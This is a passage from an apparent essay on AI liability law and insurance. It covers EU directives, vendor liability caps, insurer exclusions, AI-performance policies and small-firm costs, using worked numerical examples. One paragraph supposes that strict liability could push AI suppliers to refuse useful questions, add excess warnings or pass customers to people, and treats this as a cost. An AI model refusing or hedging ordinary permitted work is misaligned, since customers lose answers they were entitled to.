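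A separate law might have covered more of these cases. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The AI Act can require checks and punish companies that skip them, but it does not compensate customers who lose money. They still depend on each country's contract and negligence law for compensation.

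### Terms that leave the loss with the buyer

Many AI suppliers limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's 2024 terms for users outside Europe offered the service "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' payments. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, however costly the error. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan likewise makes clients bear losses from an AI agent.

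The EU directive prevents suppliers from using such terms against an injured person, but a vendor can still limit what it owes a deployer for other losses. Suppose an insurer pays a vendor $100,000 a year, the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and the vendor's assistant causes the insurer to wrongly refuse $500,000 in claims. If the policyholders recover their money, the insurer bears at least $400,000 of the loss.

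This gives the insurer a strong reason to check the assistant and the vendor only a weak one. That makes sense for mistakes about the insurer's own policies, because the insurer can check for those more cheaply. But the vendor could test for faults in the underlying product once for all its clients, so the limit leaves the cost of those faults with the wrong company. If skipping those tests saves the vendor $20,000, a $100,000 limit deters it only if skipping them raises its chance of paying the full amount by at least 20 percentage points.

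### Insurance

Insurance can turn a rare and uncertain loss into a yearly premium that depends on how well an AI system was checked. Suppose an unchecked system has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, and a well-checked one has a 2 per cent chance. The expected yearly claims are $50,000 and $20,000. An insurer that can tell which systems are well checked can charge their sellers $30,000 less. If the checking costs $20,000, the lower premium more than covers it.

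An insurer that cannot tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge both the same. An insured firm also has less reason to check its systems than an uninsured one, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers deal with this by making the client pay the first part of each loss or by inspecting the risk themselves. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Unlike an auditor whose only income is its fee, an insurer loses money when it approves a bad system. But it pays only when someone makes a claim, so it has no financial reason to look for mistakes that never lead to one.

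Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warned insurance brokers that the new product liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing cover.

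Insurers have good reason to be cautious, partly because AI failures can happen together. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million claim, expects to pay about $10 million a year. If the clients all use the same model and an update introduces a fault, the insurer could face claims of up to $1 billion. Excluding AI failures from cover leaves firms to bear their own losses, so those with enough money to lose have a reason to check the AI. It also leaves the victims of a bankrupt firm with nothing.

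Other insurers cover AI after testing it. Munich Re has insured suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018, after a technical assessment of the system. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than in its initial assessment. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to the AIUC-1 standard, which includes quarterly tests.

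A policy like Armilla's addresses models that change after an audit, because the insurer loses money if quality declines. It gives less protection against a system that was poor from the start, unless the insurer refuses to cover it or charges much more. These products are too new for anyone to know whether insured systems fail less often. Even if they do, the insurance may not be the reason, because firms that volunteer for testing are probably already more careful than most.

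### Objections and replies

Even a customer who notices the harm may struggle to prove what caused it. A wrong answer might come from the model, the vendor's software or the deployer's outdated documents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses this difficulty with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who sees gaps after the withdrawal of the AI liability directive. But a customer does not always need to know which company made the mistake. Moffatt needed only a screenshot of the answer and evidence of relying on it. Where the product liability directive applies, a victim can claim the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost.

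Complete records would help further, especially if deployers had to give customers a copy. Records help much less when the AI fails to act. If a hospital's model does not raise an alarm, a court still has to decide whether an alarm would have saved the patient, and the directive's presumptions can only ease that problem.

A seller may also be too small to pay. If a start-up has only $500,000, a $2 million penalty deters it no more than a $500,000 one. If it would save $20,000 by not checking, the chance of being caught must be at least 4 per cent for the penalty to deter it. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would help, and so would making a larger company in the supply chain liable. The directive partly does the latter. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product is liable to the victim, and it may agree in advance not to recover the money from the small firm. A manufacturer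 that agrees to this has good reason to test the software itself.

Liability could also make suppliers too cautious. The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability, liability without fault, could hinder innovation. An AI supplier might refuse to answer useful questions, add too many warnings or pass every customer to a person. Suppose an answer is worth $1 to a customer, costs 10 cents to supply and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 of harm. The harm averages 50 cents per answer, so the total cost is 60 cents and the answer is still worth supplying. A supplier that bears the harm would have to charge at least 60 cents, which customers should accept if they know that it will compensate them. A free service cannot charge for the answer, so it might withdraw it.

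A fault-based rule reduces this danger, because a supplier that took reasonable care does not pay. But a court must then judge how much checking was reasonable, which buyers could not judge themselves. Strict liability avoids that question and leaves the supplier to compare the cost of checking with the cost of failure. It therefore suits hidden quality better when the harm is clear and the supplier can charge for the risk. For a free, general-purpose chatbot, the case for a fault-based rule is stronger.

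The cost of proving that they took care may keep small, careful firms out of the market. A $20,000 assessment adds 20 cents per conversation for a firm that handles 100,000 conversations, but only 0.2 cents for one that handles 10 million. Januschewsky, who builds software himself, argues that the new directive matters more than the AI Act for small software firms. Exempting small firms would leave their customers less protected, and careless firms would benefit most. Shared test suites and group insurance would lower the fixed cost without removing the duty to pay for failures. A small vendor could also sell through a larger company that tests its product, though it would probably have to give up some profit.
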